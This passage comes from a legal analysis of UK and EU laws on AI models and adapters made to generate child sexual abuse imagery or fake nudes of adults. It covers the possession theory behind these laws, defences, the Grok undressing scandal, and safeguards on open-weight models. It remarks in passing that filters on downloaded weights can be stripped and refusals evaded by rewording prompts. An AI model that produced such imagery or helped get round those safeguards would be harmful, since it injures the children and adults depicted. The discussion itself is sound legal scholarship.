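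These tests did not satisfy the critics. *Hacking tool guidance finally appears*, a post on the Cambridge researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, pointed out that the Home Office had suggested during the parliamentary debates that "likely" meant a 50% chance, but the guidance gave no figure. It also criticised the assumption that software is generally sold, and one reader noted that a new tool has no established users to count in its favour. Stuttard mainly objected that the law covered everyone who made such tools and left prosecutors to choose which of them to charge. Guidance also does not bind a court once a case has begun.

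The CyberUp Campaign's *Updated prosecutorial guidance ‘does not provide certainty’* (2020) made a similar complaint about the Act as a whole, and the security company Rapid7's *Reforming the UK’s Computer Misuse Act* (2021) still listed the threat to open-source tools among its main concerns. But the sentencing examples in the CPS guidance involve people who carried out attacks, not researchers. Lewys Martin, who pleaded guilty under section 3A, had also attacked the websites of two universities and a police force. Another defendant, Mudd, had sold a program that he and his customers used for 1.7 million attacks.

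The guidance would protect a popular base model with many lawful users, and it would count against an adapter that someone made solely to depict child abuse. It would be less helpful to the maker of a new uncensored model with few users and no commercial seller. Even if the model were innocent, its maker would depend on a prosecutor's judgement, much as Stuttard did.

### Preparation, danger and missing proof

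Lawmakers have three main reasons for punishing possession. The holder may be preparing a crime, as with the articles covered by section 6 of the Fraud Act. The item may be dangerous whatever the holder intends, as with a firearm. Or prosecutors may find it too hard to prove what the holder has done or is about to do, so the law accepts proof of possession instead.

*Proxy Crimes* (Bystranowski, 2022) examines offences that use one act as a stand-in for another. Such an offence may cover harmless people as well as dangerous ones, or exist mainly to reduce the evidence prosecutors need. Bystranowski proposes a specific defence for people charged with proxy crimes, to help legislators balance the benefits of these offences against their drawbacks.

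*Policing Possession* (Dubber, 2001) describes a New York case that shows how far a possession charge can substitute for a charge of the underlying crime. A jury acquitted a man of several burglaries but convicted him of possessing property stolen in one of them. The judge called him a "scourge to the community" and sentenced him to twenty-five years to life for the possession alone.

Dubber argues that possession has replaced vagrancy as the charge police use to remove people they consider dangerous, because it is easy to detect and prove. In 1998 possession offences accounted for 106,565 arrests in New York State, or 17.9% of the total. Only 295 of these cases ended in a verdict, but 33,219 people went to prison or jail. Some laws presumed that anyone in a car or room with drugs possessed them, and left that person to prove otherwise.

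These figures mostly concern guns and drugs, which millions of Americans own or use. Possession charges can also be rare when few people have the banned item and a senior prosecutor must approve each case, as with the 103 charges in six years under section 69. Dubber's criticism therefore applies more to a ban on uncensored models, which many people download, than to a ban on adapters made to depict child abuse.

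Husak, in *The Nature and Justifiability of Nonconsummate Offenses*, asks when the state may punish people for creating a risk rather than causing harm. He proposes five limits. Causing the eventual harm on purpose must itself be a crime. The defendant must be seriously at fault with regard to that harm. The conduct must actually make the harm more likely, and must not be too remote from it. Finally, and more tentatively, a person who abandons the risky course, such as someone who picks up an illegal weapon to hand it to the police, should escape punishment.

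Husak admits that these limits are harder to apply to simple possession, because the law often does not state which harm it aims to prevent. He also notes that people who commit the same offence pose very different levels of risk, and he thinks someone who posed no additional risk should have the chance to prove it. Other criminal lawyers would go further and keep risk-based possession offences only where the prosecution proves a further criminal intention, or where the holder failed to secure a dangerous object.

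### Applying these reasons to weights

A ban on possessing models that make child sexual abuse material clearly meets Husak's first condition, because deliberately making such material is a crime. Whether a ban on models that make sexual images of adults meets it depends on the country. Where making a fake nude of an adult for private use is legal, it makes little sense to punish someone for having a model that could make one.

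The argument for a ban is stronger because an adapter made to depict child abuse has no ordinary lawful use. A person who gives it up loses nothing that the law protects, and defences can cover investigators, moderators and authorised testers. Hacking tools are very different, because defenders need them as much as attackers do. Uncensored models and adapters of an adult's face also have innocent uses, so this argument does not apply to them. A nudification tool is closer to a single-purpose device, though an adult could consent to its use.

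An adapter's lack of lawful use does not by itself show that possessing it causes harm. The holder still has to load it with a base model and enter a prompt. Dennis Baker, a legal scholar, similarly describes the harm from owning a gun as remote because it depends on the owner or someone else independently choosing to misuse it. He therefore requires a sufficient link between the holder's own fault and the eventual harm.

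However, a person who has an adapter needs only a few more steps to make an image. Husak's example of remote conduct is getting drunk in a bar, which makes drunk driving more likely but leaves the drinker free to call a taxi. Someone who has deliberately downloaded an abusive adapter has no obvious similar precaution, apart from not using it or deleting it. Generating an image takes little time or skill and needs no contact with anyone else, so police have few chances to intervene between the download and the offence.

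The seriousness of the risk depends on whether the child depicted is real. If an adapter reproduces a real child's likeness, making even one image wrongs that child. If it depicts only invented children, much of the case against the images concerns what viewers may do later, so a ban on the adapter punishes people for risking the creation of images that may in turn lead to abuse. Husak would ask for evidence that possession leads to abuse before accepting such an offence. There are no reliable figures on how many holders of these files use them, or how many of those users go on to harm a child.

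A more practical reason for a ban is that use is hard to prove. Someone with a private copy can generate images and delete them, and if investigators cannot recover any, the adapter may be the only evidence left. Convicting people for possession alone is the shortcut that Dubber criticises, because a person who never generated anything would face the same charge. Requiring proof that the holder knew what the adapter was for would reduce the risk of convicting innocent people, and the file's name, its description and the holder's messages could often prove that knowledge.

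A different argument is that possession can itself be harmful, so there is no need to predict what the holder will do. Husak accepts that a few possession offences may punish actual harm, and gives the example of radioactive material, which is harmful even if nobody uses it. If someone trained an adapter on photographs of a particular child's abuse, keeping the adapter could be a continuing wrong to that child, as keeping the photographs is. The factsheet on the 2026 Act similarly describes training on existing abuse images as a further victimisation of the children in them.

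This argument is strong when an adapter reproduces the likeness of a known victim, who has good reason to object to the file's existence. It is weaker when a model has learned general features from thousands of pictures and nobody can recognise any child in its output. It could also apply too broadly, because it would cast suspicion on every general model trained on the original LAION-5B list.

The market argument also applies in part to abusive models, because buyers give makers a reason to produce more and some makers need abuse images for training. Free downloads don't earn makers the same profit, but the theory of aggregate harm would still support a general rule against them.

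These reasons support punishing people who knowingly possess a model made to produce child sexual abuse material, most clearly when it reproduces a real child. They do not support the same rule for uncensored models or likeness adapters of adults. The tool offences are a better precedent for those files because they require the prosecution to prove that the holder intended a crime.

### Whether synthetic images could replace real abuse

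Some opponents of a ban argue that synthetic images could reduce abuse, either because people attracted to children might use them instead of offending or because cheap synthetic pictures could put producers of real abuse imagery out of business. The US Supreme Court raised the second possibility in Ashcroft v Free Speech Coalition (2002). If either were true, punishing people for having the models could leave more children at risk.

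The evidence most often cited for the first version predates generative AI. *Pornography and Sex Crimes in the Czech Republic* (Diamond, Jozifkova and Weiss, 2011) studied what happened after the country legalised pornography at the end of communist rule. Possessing sexual images of children was also legal there for many years. Reported child sexual abuse fell during that period, as it had in Denmark and Japan. But policing, family life and people's willingness to report abuse may also have changed in those years, so the study does not show that the images caused the fall.

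Studies of offenders also leave open whether viewing images makes abuse more or less likely. *Contact Sexual Offending by Men With Online Sexual Offenses* (Seto, Hanson and Babchishin, 2011) combined earlier studies, mostly of men caught with abuse images. About 12% of the men had an official record of a contact sexual offence, but in the six samples that included the men's own accounts, about 55% admitted one. During follow-up periods of one and a half to six years, 2% committed a new contact offence that came to official attention. No controlled trial has tested synthetic images as a substitute.

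The evidence against the second version, in which synthetic pictures displace real ones, is stronger. According to the factsheet on the 2026 Act, members of abuse forums often trade newly made images of real abuse for access to exclusive areas. A synthetic picture is a poor replacement if the group values proof that the abuse took place. Some of the models also depend on real abuse images for training, and many reproduce the likenesses of real children.

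Even if substitution worked for some people, it would not justify letting adapters trained on images of identified victims circulate freely. At most, it would support research with models that used no abuse images and depicted no real people. Uncertainty about the effects is a better reason to avoid long sentences for merely possessing such a model than to reject a ban.

### Searches and private life

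A possession offence brings the police into people's homes. Dubber considers this one of the main differences from the old vagrancy laws, which dealt with behaviour in public. The British offence of carrying an offensive weapon is also limited to public places. In Stanley v Georgia (1969), the US Supreme Court protected the private possession of obscene material at home, though it later refused to extend that protection to child sexual abuse material.

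Searching for weights can be especially intrusive. Dubber observes that a search for small objects has almost no natural limit, because they could be anywhere. An adapter of a few megabytes could be on any phone, laptop or memory card in a house, alongside messages, medical records and family photographs, so investigators may read a great deal about people who are not suspects.

This intrusion on privacy is easier to justify when police have specific evidence, such as a payment to someone selling abusive models. It is much harder to justify if owning an uncensored model is enough for suspicion, because police could then search many people over a lawful download. The privacy argument therefore supports the same limits as the argument from fault: a narrow definition of the banned models, proof of knowledge and a defence for people who promptly delete or report what they find.

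## The two British offences on image generators

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* uses both approaches in two offences it adds to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, the main law on sexual crime in England and Wales. Section 46A covers models that produce child sexual abuse imagery and, like the older laws on illegal images, punishes possession. Section 66I covers tools that produce fake intimate images of adults. It is closer to the laws on hacking tools, because it punishes making or supplying a tool but not possessing one. Parliament passed the two offences together, but only section 66I came into force within two months.

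### From announcement to statute

In February 2025 ministers announced an offence of possessing, creating or distributing AI models designed to generate child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation, which had campaigned for the offence, said it would outlaw models optimised for "the most severe forms" of such material. The offence Parliament passed is wider because it has no severity threshold, so it can cover a model made to produce any indecent picture of a child.

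Ten months later, in its strategy on violence against women and girls, the government promised to ban nudification tools. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI nudification app ban and on-device protections for children welcomed* (2025) gave figures from Report Remove, a British service through which children can report nude images of themselves. In 19% of the confirmed reports, someone had digitally altered the imagery, including with nudification apps. The offence that followed is about images of adults, but the same apps often work on images of children too.

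The Grok scandal broke within weeks of that promise. By early January 2026, the use of Grok, X's chatbot, to undress women in images had become a national controversy. *New Law Criminalises Deepfake Creation* (2026), by the law firm Olliers, reports that some users had also produced child abuse images. Ofcom, the media regulator, opened an investigation into whether X had facilitated illegal content.

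The government first responded with two offences that Parliament had passed in 2025 but that were not yet in force. Sections 66E and 66F of the Sexual Offences Act make it a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. On 12 January the technology secretary announced that these would become priority offences under the Online Safety Act 2023, which means platforms must take active measures to keep users from encountering the illegal content. Both offences came into force on 6 February.

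Meanwhile, the Crime and Policing Bill had reached the House of Lords. Baroness Bertin, a Conservative peer who had led a review of online pornography, proposed an amendment to ban nudification tools. Hanson and Levitt (2026) set out the ministers' own version, which became section 66I, in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, written on 23 February. They credited both Bertin's amendment and the December strategy. The scandal probably hastened the ban, but ministers had promised it before most people had heard of the problem with Grok.

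Ministers also rewrote the older offence. The bill had originally banned making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a "CSA image-generator". Read literally, this meant a person could only "adapt" something that was already a CSA image-generator, so someone who turned an ordinary model into an abusive one could have argued that the offence did not cover them. Lord Hanson's amendment, in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* papers, split the offence in two at the Lords report stage in March 2026. One part now covers making or adapting anything for the purpose of creating abuse images, and the other covers possessing or supplying the result. Ministers called the change technical, but it removed that possible defence.

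The bill received royal assent on 29 April 2026.

### What section 46A covers

A CSA image-generator is a thing "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of, CSA images". A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. Weights are information in electronic form, so the definition can cover a full fine-tune, a merge or an adapter. Because a service counts, the operator of an abusive website can be guilty of supplying an image-generator even if no customer receives the weights.

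The word "facilitating" matters for adapters because, without it, the holder of an abusive adapter could argue that the base model creates the images. But the word is broad enough that section 46A might also cover a list of prompts written to produce abuse images, since the list is information in electronic form and was made to help people create them. Such a list might therefore fall under both section 46A, which carries a maximum sentence of five years, and the offence on paedophile manuals, which carries a maximum of three.

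A "CSA image" is either an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child, as defined in the Protection of Children Act 1978, or a "prohibited image" under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009. The second category covers drawings, cartoons and other pictures that do not look like photographs. To be prohibited, a picture must be pornographic, must be grossly offensive or otherwise obscene, and must show certain sexual acts or focus on certain parts of the body.

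Because the offence covers drawings, possessing a model made to produce prohibited drawings oddly carries a higher maximum sentence (five years) than possessing such a drawing (three years). Parliament may have thought a generator is worse because it can produce any number of pictures, but that is harder to accept when the model produces only cartoons of invented children, since its output harms no identifiable child. Scotland's version of the offence covers only photographs and pseudo-photographs, so it would not apply to such a model. Northern Ireland's version includes drawings, as in England and Wales.

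As in the law on offensive weapons, "made or adapted for use" refers to the purpose for which someone made or adapted the thing, regardless of what the holder plans to do with it. Someone who keeps an abusive adapter therefore possesses a CSA image-generator even if they never intend to load it. Downloading an ordinary base model to make abuse images is not an offence under section 46A unless the person goes on to adapt the model, although making a single image would be a crime under the 1978 Act.

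The Act does not specify how a court should decide what a model was made for. The maker's messages, the training pictures, the file's description and the images the model produces could all be evidence. For an adapter trained on abuse images and advertised on an abuse forum, this evidence will all support the same conclusion. It may conflict for a model merged from several others, or for an adult-content model that also readily depicts children.

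### Defences and the burden of proof

Section 46A has two general defences. A person charged with possessing a CSA image-generator can avoid conviction by proving that they were sent it without any request and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A person charged with possessing, supplying or offering to supply one also has a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was.

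The latter defence has two parts, and the defendant must prove both. Honest ignorance is not enough if the file's name, its description or the site it came from would have made a sensible person suspicious, so a defendant can be imprisoned for carelessness even if they never used the file.

These defences reverse the burden of proof, so the defendant must show that the defence is more likely true than not. Suppose a man downloads a thousand adapters in bulk from a public site and one of them is abusive. The jury thinks there is a 40% chance that he neither knew nor had cause to suspect that it was abusive. Under section 46A, the jury should convict him, although he would be acquitted if the prosecution had to disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt.

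Courts have sometimes reduced the burden that such provisions place on defendants. In R v Lambert (2001), a drugs case, most of the judges in the House of Lords thought that human rights law allowed them to read "prove" as requiring the defendant only to produce some evidence, after which the prosecution would have to disprove the defence. Courts might do the same here, because knowledge is central to a person's guilt and the possible sentence is long. But they have accepted similar burdens for indecent photographs, and a defendant usually knows best how a file reached their computer.

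The defences may not protect someone who discovers only after downloading a model that it generates abuse imagery. For example, a woman might download what she believes is an ordinary portrait model, see from its output that it is abusive, and delete it an hour later. The ignorance defence covers her only until she sees the output. The defence for unsolicited files allows a reasonable time to get rid of them, but she asked for this one. Her lawyer could argue that she requested a portrait model and received something else, and prosecutors would be unlikely to charge her. Still, the Act expressly protects websites that host users' files if they promptly remove a generator on learning of it, and it gives her no equally clear protection.

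Unlike the older offence of possessing an indecent photograph, section 46A also has no general defence of having a "legitimate reason". Section 46B instead gives a defence to people who prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime anywhere in the world, or for criminal proceedings. Further defences cover the intelligence agencies and Ofcom's online safety work. In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), ministers announced separate arrangements for authorised testing of models. An academic or journalist studying how these models spread would have to show that the work counted as preventing or detecting crime.

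The defences for unsolicited files and ignorance do not apply to a charge of making or adapting a generator. This is reasonable if a court reads "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" CSA images as requiring the maker to intend that use, because nobody can intend it unknowingly. But the words could also describe the finished thing, regardless of the maker's intent. A hobbyist who unknowingly included an abusive adapter in a merge might then be guilty with no defence, while someone who downloaded the same merge could plead ignorance. The first reading is much more likely to prevail, because courts normally presume that a serious offence requires a guilty mind unless Parliament clearly excludes that requirement.

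Copying could raise a similar problem. If courts extended the Bowden ruling, which treats downloading a photograph as making one, to models, prosecutors could charge anyone who downloads a generator with making it and so avoid the defences for possession. Courts have good reason to interpret "make" more narrowly here, because the 2026 Act lists possession separately and gives it its own defences, which would have little point if every download were also making.

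### Companies, acts abroad and other consequences

If a company commits the offence, section 46C makes a director, manager, secretary or similar officer liable too if prosecutors show that they consented to it or connived at it. Connivance roughly means knowing about the offence and letting it continue. A director who carelessly failed to notice that the company's website was supplying abusive models would not be liable in this way. The same rule applies to partners in a partnership and to whoever manages an unincorporated association. This could include the administrators of an online community, if it is organised enough to count as an association.

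The offence covers acts abroad by British nationals and companies formed under British law, so a British citizen who trains an abusive adapter in Spain is liable even if Spanish law allows it. It does not cover a foreign citizen who does the same there, although prosecutors might argue that supplying the file to someone in England is an act committed partly in England.

An offender sentenced to at least twelve months in prison, or six months in Northern Ireland, must also register with the police as a sex offender. The Act also removes a defence normally available to victims of slavery or trafficking who are forced to commit a crime. It keeps that defence for section 66I, though the rules on company officers and acts abroad are the same.

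Unlike the offence on paedophile manuals, section 46A does not require the Director of Public Prosecutions to consent to each prosecution. It is therefore more important that the police and ordinary prosecutors use it carefully, especially against people whose only fault was failing to be suspicious of a file.

### What section 66I covers

Section 66I makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". The maximum sentence is three years. As in section 46A, a "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, and it may create the images or help to create them.

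According to Helen Holder, a partner at the law firm Kangs, a purported intimate image must appear to be, or to include, a photograph or film of a person, but can't be solely a genuine one. It must also appear to show an adult, and must show that adult in an intimate state. The person it purports to show must actually exist. A model that generates only invented adults should therefore fall outside the offence, which excludes much lawful adult imagery.

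Under the Act, a tool's purpose depends on whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant was making or supplying it to generate intimate images. The prosecutor does not have to prove what the developer was thinking. A developer whose website advertises undressing cannot escape liability by claiming to have had photo restoration in mind.

The test applies to each act of making or supplying, so supplying the same file can be lawful for one person and unlawful for another. Suppose a company publishes a general inpainting model for repairing photographs, and someone else puts the unchanged model on a website called an "undresser" and charges for access. The company has not supplied the model for making intimate images, but the website's operator has. Under section 46A, by contrast, the supply offence depends on what someone made or adapted the thing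 for. A man who recommends an unmodified base model to members of an abuse forum and sends them copies may not be supplying a CSA image-generator, unless he has changed the model or built it into something new. He might instead be guilty of encouraging or assisting the crimes they commit with it.

The reasonable-person test in section 66I also largely serves the same purpose as the ignorance defence in section 46A. If nobody could have guessed that a file was an undressing tool, a reasonable person would not conclude that its supplier provided it for that use. The prosecution must prove this part of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, so section 66I protects an innocent supplier better than section 46A does.

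Hanson and Levitt say the offence covers all intimate image generators, whether people use them for consensual or non-consensual images. The offence therefore covers a service for couples who want fake nudes of each other. Consent is relevant only to a defence, which requires the supplier to prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent anyone from using the tool to make such images without the depicted person's consent.

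A hosted service could at least try to meet that standard by verifying the identity of the person in each photograph, asking that person directly for consent, refusing pictures of anyone else and keeping records. Asking the user to tick a box would probably not be enough, and most of the nudification websites that Gibson and colleagues examined did not even do that.

Someone who publishes the weights of an undressing model can almost never satisfy the defence, because they cannot check whose photographs users put into the model. A licence that forbids abuse is a step, but it prevents very little abuse. A court might say that the reasonable step was to keep the weights on a server, and then the defence would rarely help anyone who shares such a model as a file.

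Section 66I applies only in England and Wales, whereas versions of the CSA image-generator offence cover the whole United Kingdom. Section 66I's rule on acts abroad covers British nationals outside the United Kingdom. A British developer who supplies an undressing app from Lisbon can therefore commit the offence, but one who supplies it from Glasgow might not, unless the supply takes place partly in England or Wales.

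### Why section 66I leaves out possession

Hanson and Levitt explain that the ban will target the people and companies who design, supply and profit from these tools, "rather than focussing on the individuals using such tools". One undressing website may have many thousands of customers, so prosecuting its operator could stop far more abuse than prosecuting customers one at a time.

The law already covered those customers when they used the tools. PHB's *UK Online Safety Rules and Age Checks* (2026), a guide for individuals, explains that creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent is an offence even if nobody else sees it. Asking someone to create one is also an offence. A possession offence would therefore mainly have extended the law to people who had a tool but had not used it, or whose use the police could not prove.

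Adults' ability to consent justifies the difference between the two offences better than the ministers' explanation does. A person may have an undressing model to make pictures of a willing partner, and it would be strange to ban possession of the model when making those pictures is legal. Nobody can give valid consent to child sexual abuse imagery, so a person who has a model made for it has no similar reason to keep it. The ministers' explanation does not fully account for the difference, because people also design, supply and profit from models that generate child sexual abuse material, and section 46A still punishes mere possession of those.

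Because the offence for adult imagery leaves out possession, police may be unable to charge a man whose laptop holds an undressing model and hundreds of ordinary photographs of his colleagues, but no fake images. He could have generated the images and deleted them. Parliament accepted that risk for imagery of adults, but made it an offence to possess a generator for abuse imagery of children.

### One user's acts under both offences

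Suppose a man in Leeds downloads a fine-tuned model, merges it with another model, posts the merged model on a forum and then uses it to generate an image. The table shows his legal position if both offences are in force and he knows what the model is for.

| Act | Model made to depict child sexual abuse | Model made to undress adults |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads the model | Possession under section 46A | No offence |
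| Merges it with another model | Making or adapting under section 46A | Making or adapting under section 66I |
| Posts the merge on a forum | Supply under section 46A | Supply under section 66I |
| Generates an image | Making an indecent pseudo-photograph under the 1978 Act | Creating a purported intimate image under section 66E, if the adult did not consent |

With the child abuse model, he commits an offence at every stage. The download and the next two acts each carry a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Making the image is the most serious offence, since the maximum for making an indecent pseudo-photograph is ten years. A court that convicted him of everything would normally set a total sentence that reflected his conduct as a whole, rather than adding up the maximums.

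Keeping an undressing model is lawful, but merging it with another is probably an offence under section 66I. Ministers said the section was aimed at designers and suppliers, but the offence of making or adapting does not require any intention to supply. A man who combines two undressing models for his own use has adapted a model, and a reasonable person would probably say he did so to generate intimate images. He could face up to three years in prison. Merging takes little more effort than downloading, so the distinction between users and makers is less clear than ministers suggested.

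If the only person he ever depicts is his partner, a consenting adult, generating the picture is not an offence under section 66E, but merging the models may still be one under section 66I. He would then need the defence of having taken all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use. Keeping the merge on a password-protected computer and using it only with his partner's agreement might be enough, but the defence would be very difficult if he posted the merge on a forum.

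The result is less certain if he never saves a merge and instead loads two adapters together each time he generates a picture. A prosecutor could argue that this adapts the program for making intimate images, even though the combination disappears when he closes the program. He could reply that he only used two adapters that already existed. If courts accepted his argument, liability would depend on whether he saved the merge. If they rejected it, section 66I would cover almost everyone who runs an undressing model at home, even though it contains no possession offence.

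Anyone who downloads the child abuse version of the merge from the forum possesses a CSA image-generator and must prove a defence to avoid conviction, whereas possessing the undressing version is not an offence.

Suppose the man did not know that the model he downloaded was made to produce abuse imagery, because its uploader had labelled it as a portrait model. He has a defence to charges of possession and supply under section 46A if he proves that he had no cause to suspect this. The forum where he found the model, the pictures on the download page and what he saw when he tested the merge would all matter. He cannot use that defence for making the merge, so he would have to persuade the court that the offence of making or adapting requires a criminal purpose.

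### Tools with many uses

The main criticism of section 46A in the Lords was that it does not reach general-purpose models. According to the explanatory statement for one amendment in UK Parliament's papers, the bill bans models specifically designed to create CSA images, but people can still use general-purpose models to create them. The amendment would have required providers of generative AI services to assess the risk of their services being used this way, without making general-purpose models illegal. The government had committed only to allowing providers to make such assessments, according to the same statement.

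Grok is a chatbot with many functions, and nobody seriously suggests that its developers made or adapted it to produce child sexual abuse imagery. Section 46A would therefore not have applied to it, regardless of what some users produced with it.

Section 66I is less clear, because a court must consider "all the circumstances" of the supply. When a company launches a general image editor, a reasonable person would probably not think it is supplying a generator of intimate images. That could change if the company learns that users are undressing thousands of women and leaves the function running, or if it advertises how few restrictions the editor has. The company would then have to prove that it had taken all reasonable steps. Ministers say the offence will "capture all intimate image generators", which is consistent with this reading but leaves open when a tool with many uses becomes one.

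The government's broader answer is that other laws deal with general-purpose services. Creating and requesting non-consensual intimate images are becoming priority offences, so platforms will have to act against the images, and Ofcom can investigate platforms that fail to do so. This approach is sensible for a service like Grok because the operator can change the model's filters overnight, so a regulator can get results without proving that the tool was made for abuse.

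Regulating operators works less well for general-purpose weights that people run at home, because no operator is involved once they have the file. The criminal law can still punish the user for each illegal image, but the police have to find the image or other evidence of it. Extending the two offences to any model capable of producing such images would close this gap, but it would also make suspects of millions of people who have ordinary base models. Requiring developers to assess the risk before they release a model, as the amendment proposed for services, would be a much more proportionate way to reduce the gap.

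### Commencement and prosecutions

Section 66I came into force on 29 June 2026. On 15 October the Home Office published *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), ten pages of guidance for police in England and Wales. The guidance has no statutory force, so it cannot change what the offence covers, but officers will probably rely on it when deciding whether to investigate a general image editor.

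No charge under section 66I appears to be public yet. The offence is only five months old, and for most of that time the police had no guidance on it. Investigating a website's operator can also take many months, particularly if the operator is abroad. The lack of cases is therefore weak evidence about how well the offence works. It also means that no court has yet interpreted the reasonable-person test or decided which steps are enough for the defence.

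Section 46A has taken longer to come into force than the nudification ban, although ministers announced it ten months earlier. The official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked it as prospective (not yet in force) on 25 August 2026. From late June until at least that date, England had a specific offence of supplying a tool for making fake nudes of adults, but none of supplying a model made solely to depict child sexual abuse. Section 66I did not cover such models because it applies only to images that appear to show adults, though it could apply to an undressing app that worked on photographs of both adults and children.

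In the meantime, prosecutors could charge a supplier with assisting buyers' crimes if they could prove the supplier believed the buyers would commit them, but possessing the model was not itself an offence.

Criminal offences do not apply to the past, so nobody can face a charge under section 46A for training or sharing a model before the section comes into force. But possession continues from day to day, so anyone who still has an abusive model when the offence begins will be committing it from then on, even if they downloaded the file years earlier.

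## European Union and Australian rules on making and supplying generators

Britain put its two offences in one criminal statute, but the European Union divides the subject between a product law and a criminal law. The AI Act, which regulates AI systems much as other EU laws regulate toys or machinery, has banned certain generators of NCII and CSAM from the market since 2 December 2026. A revised directive on child sexual abuse will require member states to criminalise designing, adapting or distributing an AI system built to produce CSAM, but the EU has not yet formally adopted it.

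### How the ban entered the AI Act

The European Commission's draft of November 2025, which aimed to simplify the AI Act and postpone some deadlines, did not include a ban. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, traces the ban to March 2026, when the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each added a version. The Grok scandal had begun about two months earlier. According to an April note by the Council of the EU (2026), both institutions wanted narrow wording that would not cover harmless systems.

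The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two points to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices. They prohibit "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of AI systems that generate two kinds of material. Point (ba) covers realistic images, video or audio of "an identifiable natural person's intimate parts", or of such a person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material as defined in the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse, a definition that includes realistic images of children who do not exist.

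That list does not include making a system. Recital 12, one of the numbered explanations before the articles of an EU law, states that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images. Under section 46A of the British law, by contrast, a person can be punished for making an abusive model even if they never show it to anyone.

The recital also narrows the ban on imagery of adults. The ban does not cover cartoons, or realistic pictures of a woman in underwear if her intimate parts are not exposed, so it may not have covered many of the bikini pictures that Grok's users requested. It does cover realistic bodies in absurd settings, such as a fake nude of a politician on the moon. Brightening or captioning an existing nude is allowed, but altering it to expose more of the body is not.

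### What a provider must not release

A provider is a person or company that develops a system and releases it under its own name. A provider breaks the rule if generating NCII or CSAM is the system's "intended purpose". The AI Act ties this term to the provider's own instructions, advertising and technical documents, so the rule is easy to apply to a website that advertises undressing. It is harder to apply to an uploader who omits the sexual purpose from the model's description, as Hawkins and colleagues suspect some do.

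A service that makes fake nudes of consenting adults can stay on the market, but under Recital 12 it should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. This is similar to the defence in section 66I, except that a British supplier has to prove it took all reasonable steps.

A provider can also break the rule without wanting anyone to make such images, if the images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent this output and correct misuse that the provider observes or others report.

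The regulation does not define "reproducible", but the word presumably excludes one-off results. Suppose testers give an image editor 1,000 plain requests to undress a person in a photograph. If it complies 600 times, the outcome is clearly reproducible. If it complies once and the testers cannot get the same result again, it probably is not. The regulation gives no threshold for the cases in between.

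This second route makes the EU ban much wider than section 46A because it applies to general-purpose systems. A company that launches a photo editor with no protection against being used to undress people could break the rule even if its staff never considered that use. The unsuccessful House of Lords amendment on general-purpose services would only have required providers to assess the risk, whereas the EU prohibits them from releasing the system until they have dealt with it.

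Recital 12 lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abusive users. It treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. This is softer than the article's "reliably prevent". No known filter stops every attempt, so a literal reading of the article would threaten almost every capable image generator. Courts cannot use a recital to contradict an article, but they can use one to interpret a vague word such as "adequate", and probably will here.

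### Safeguards on open models

Recital 12 requires corrective measures only where they are reasonable given the system and its "release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". This matters because a developer cannot change the filters on copies that others have downloaded. An open-source developer would probably not have to recall those copies, but it might have to fix the next version, withdraw the old one from its own page or warn users.

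The recital is stricter about safeguards before release. Developers must plan for foreseeable ways of getting round them "without significant technical modification". Retraining the whole model is clearly a significant modification, and rewording a prompt is not. Running a downloaded copy without its separate filter is closer to rewording a prompt, since the weights stay the same and the user needs no training data. If courts agree, a removable filter will count for little, and developers who release their weights openly will have to rely on protections built into the weights, for example by leaving sexual images out of the training data.

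Adapters are the most difficult case. Training one requires a chosen set of pictures, but loading one that someone else has trained takes almost no effort. A regulator could therefore argue that abusive output is foreseeable from any popular base model, because abusive adapters for it already exist.

That reading would make base model developers responsible for files they never saw and could not have prevented. It would also conflict with the narrow scope that both institutions wanted. It makes more sense to treat training the adapter as the significant modification, whoever does it, and to hold the base model's developer responsible only for what the model can do without the adapter.

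### Whether bare weights are an "AI system"

The ban applies to an "AI system", but people who share abusive models usually upload only weights. The AI Act's original recital 97 explains that models are essential parts of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own", because they need further components such as a user interface. The Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, but Article 5 does not mention models.

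An uploader could therefore argue that a weights file is only a component. The argument is strongest for an adapter, which does nothing without a base model. It is weaker for a full model that comes with the code to run it, and it fails for a web page that generates pictures from visitors' prompts. Recital 12's reference to open-source releases shows that lawmakers expected the ban to cover some downloadable systems, but it does not make every downloadable file a system.

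Even a complete system is covered only if it is "placed on the market", which the AI Act defines as first supplying it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. A company that gives away an undressing app to attract customers is therefore covered. A hobbyist who shares one on a forum without earning anything has a good argument that the activity is not commercial. Someone who reposts an unchanged system after a website has removed it might also argue that this was not the first time it was supplied.

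The AI Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not help either uploader, because it excludes systems covered by Article 5. But losing the exemption does not bring a file within the ban if the file was never a system or never on the market. The Commission's first guidelines on Article 5, from February 2025, do not address this problem because they predate the new points.

If a hobbyist in Lyon trained an adapter to undress women in images and posted it for free, a regulator enforcing the AI Act would have to show that the adapter is a system and that the upload is commercial. On the present wording, the regulator would probably lose. In England, posting the adapter would be supply under section 66I. A company that built the same adapter into a paid website would clearly break the AI Act's rule.

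Model hubs have separate duties to act on illegal content under another EU law, the Digital Services Act.

### People who store or use a model at home

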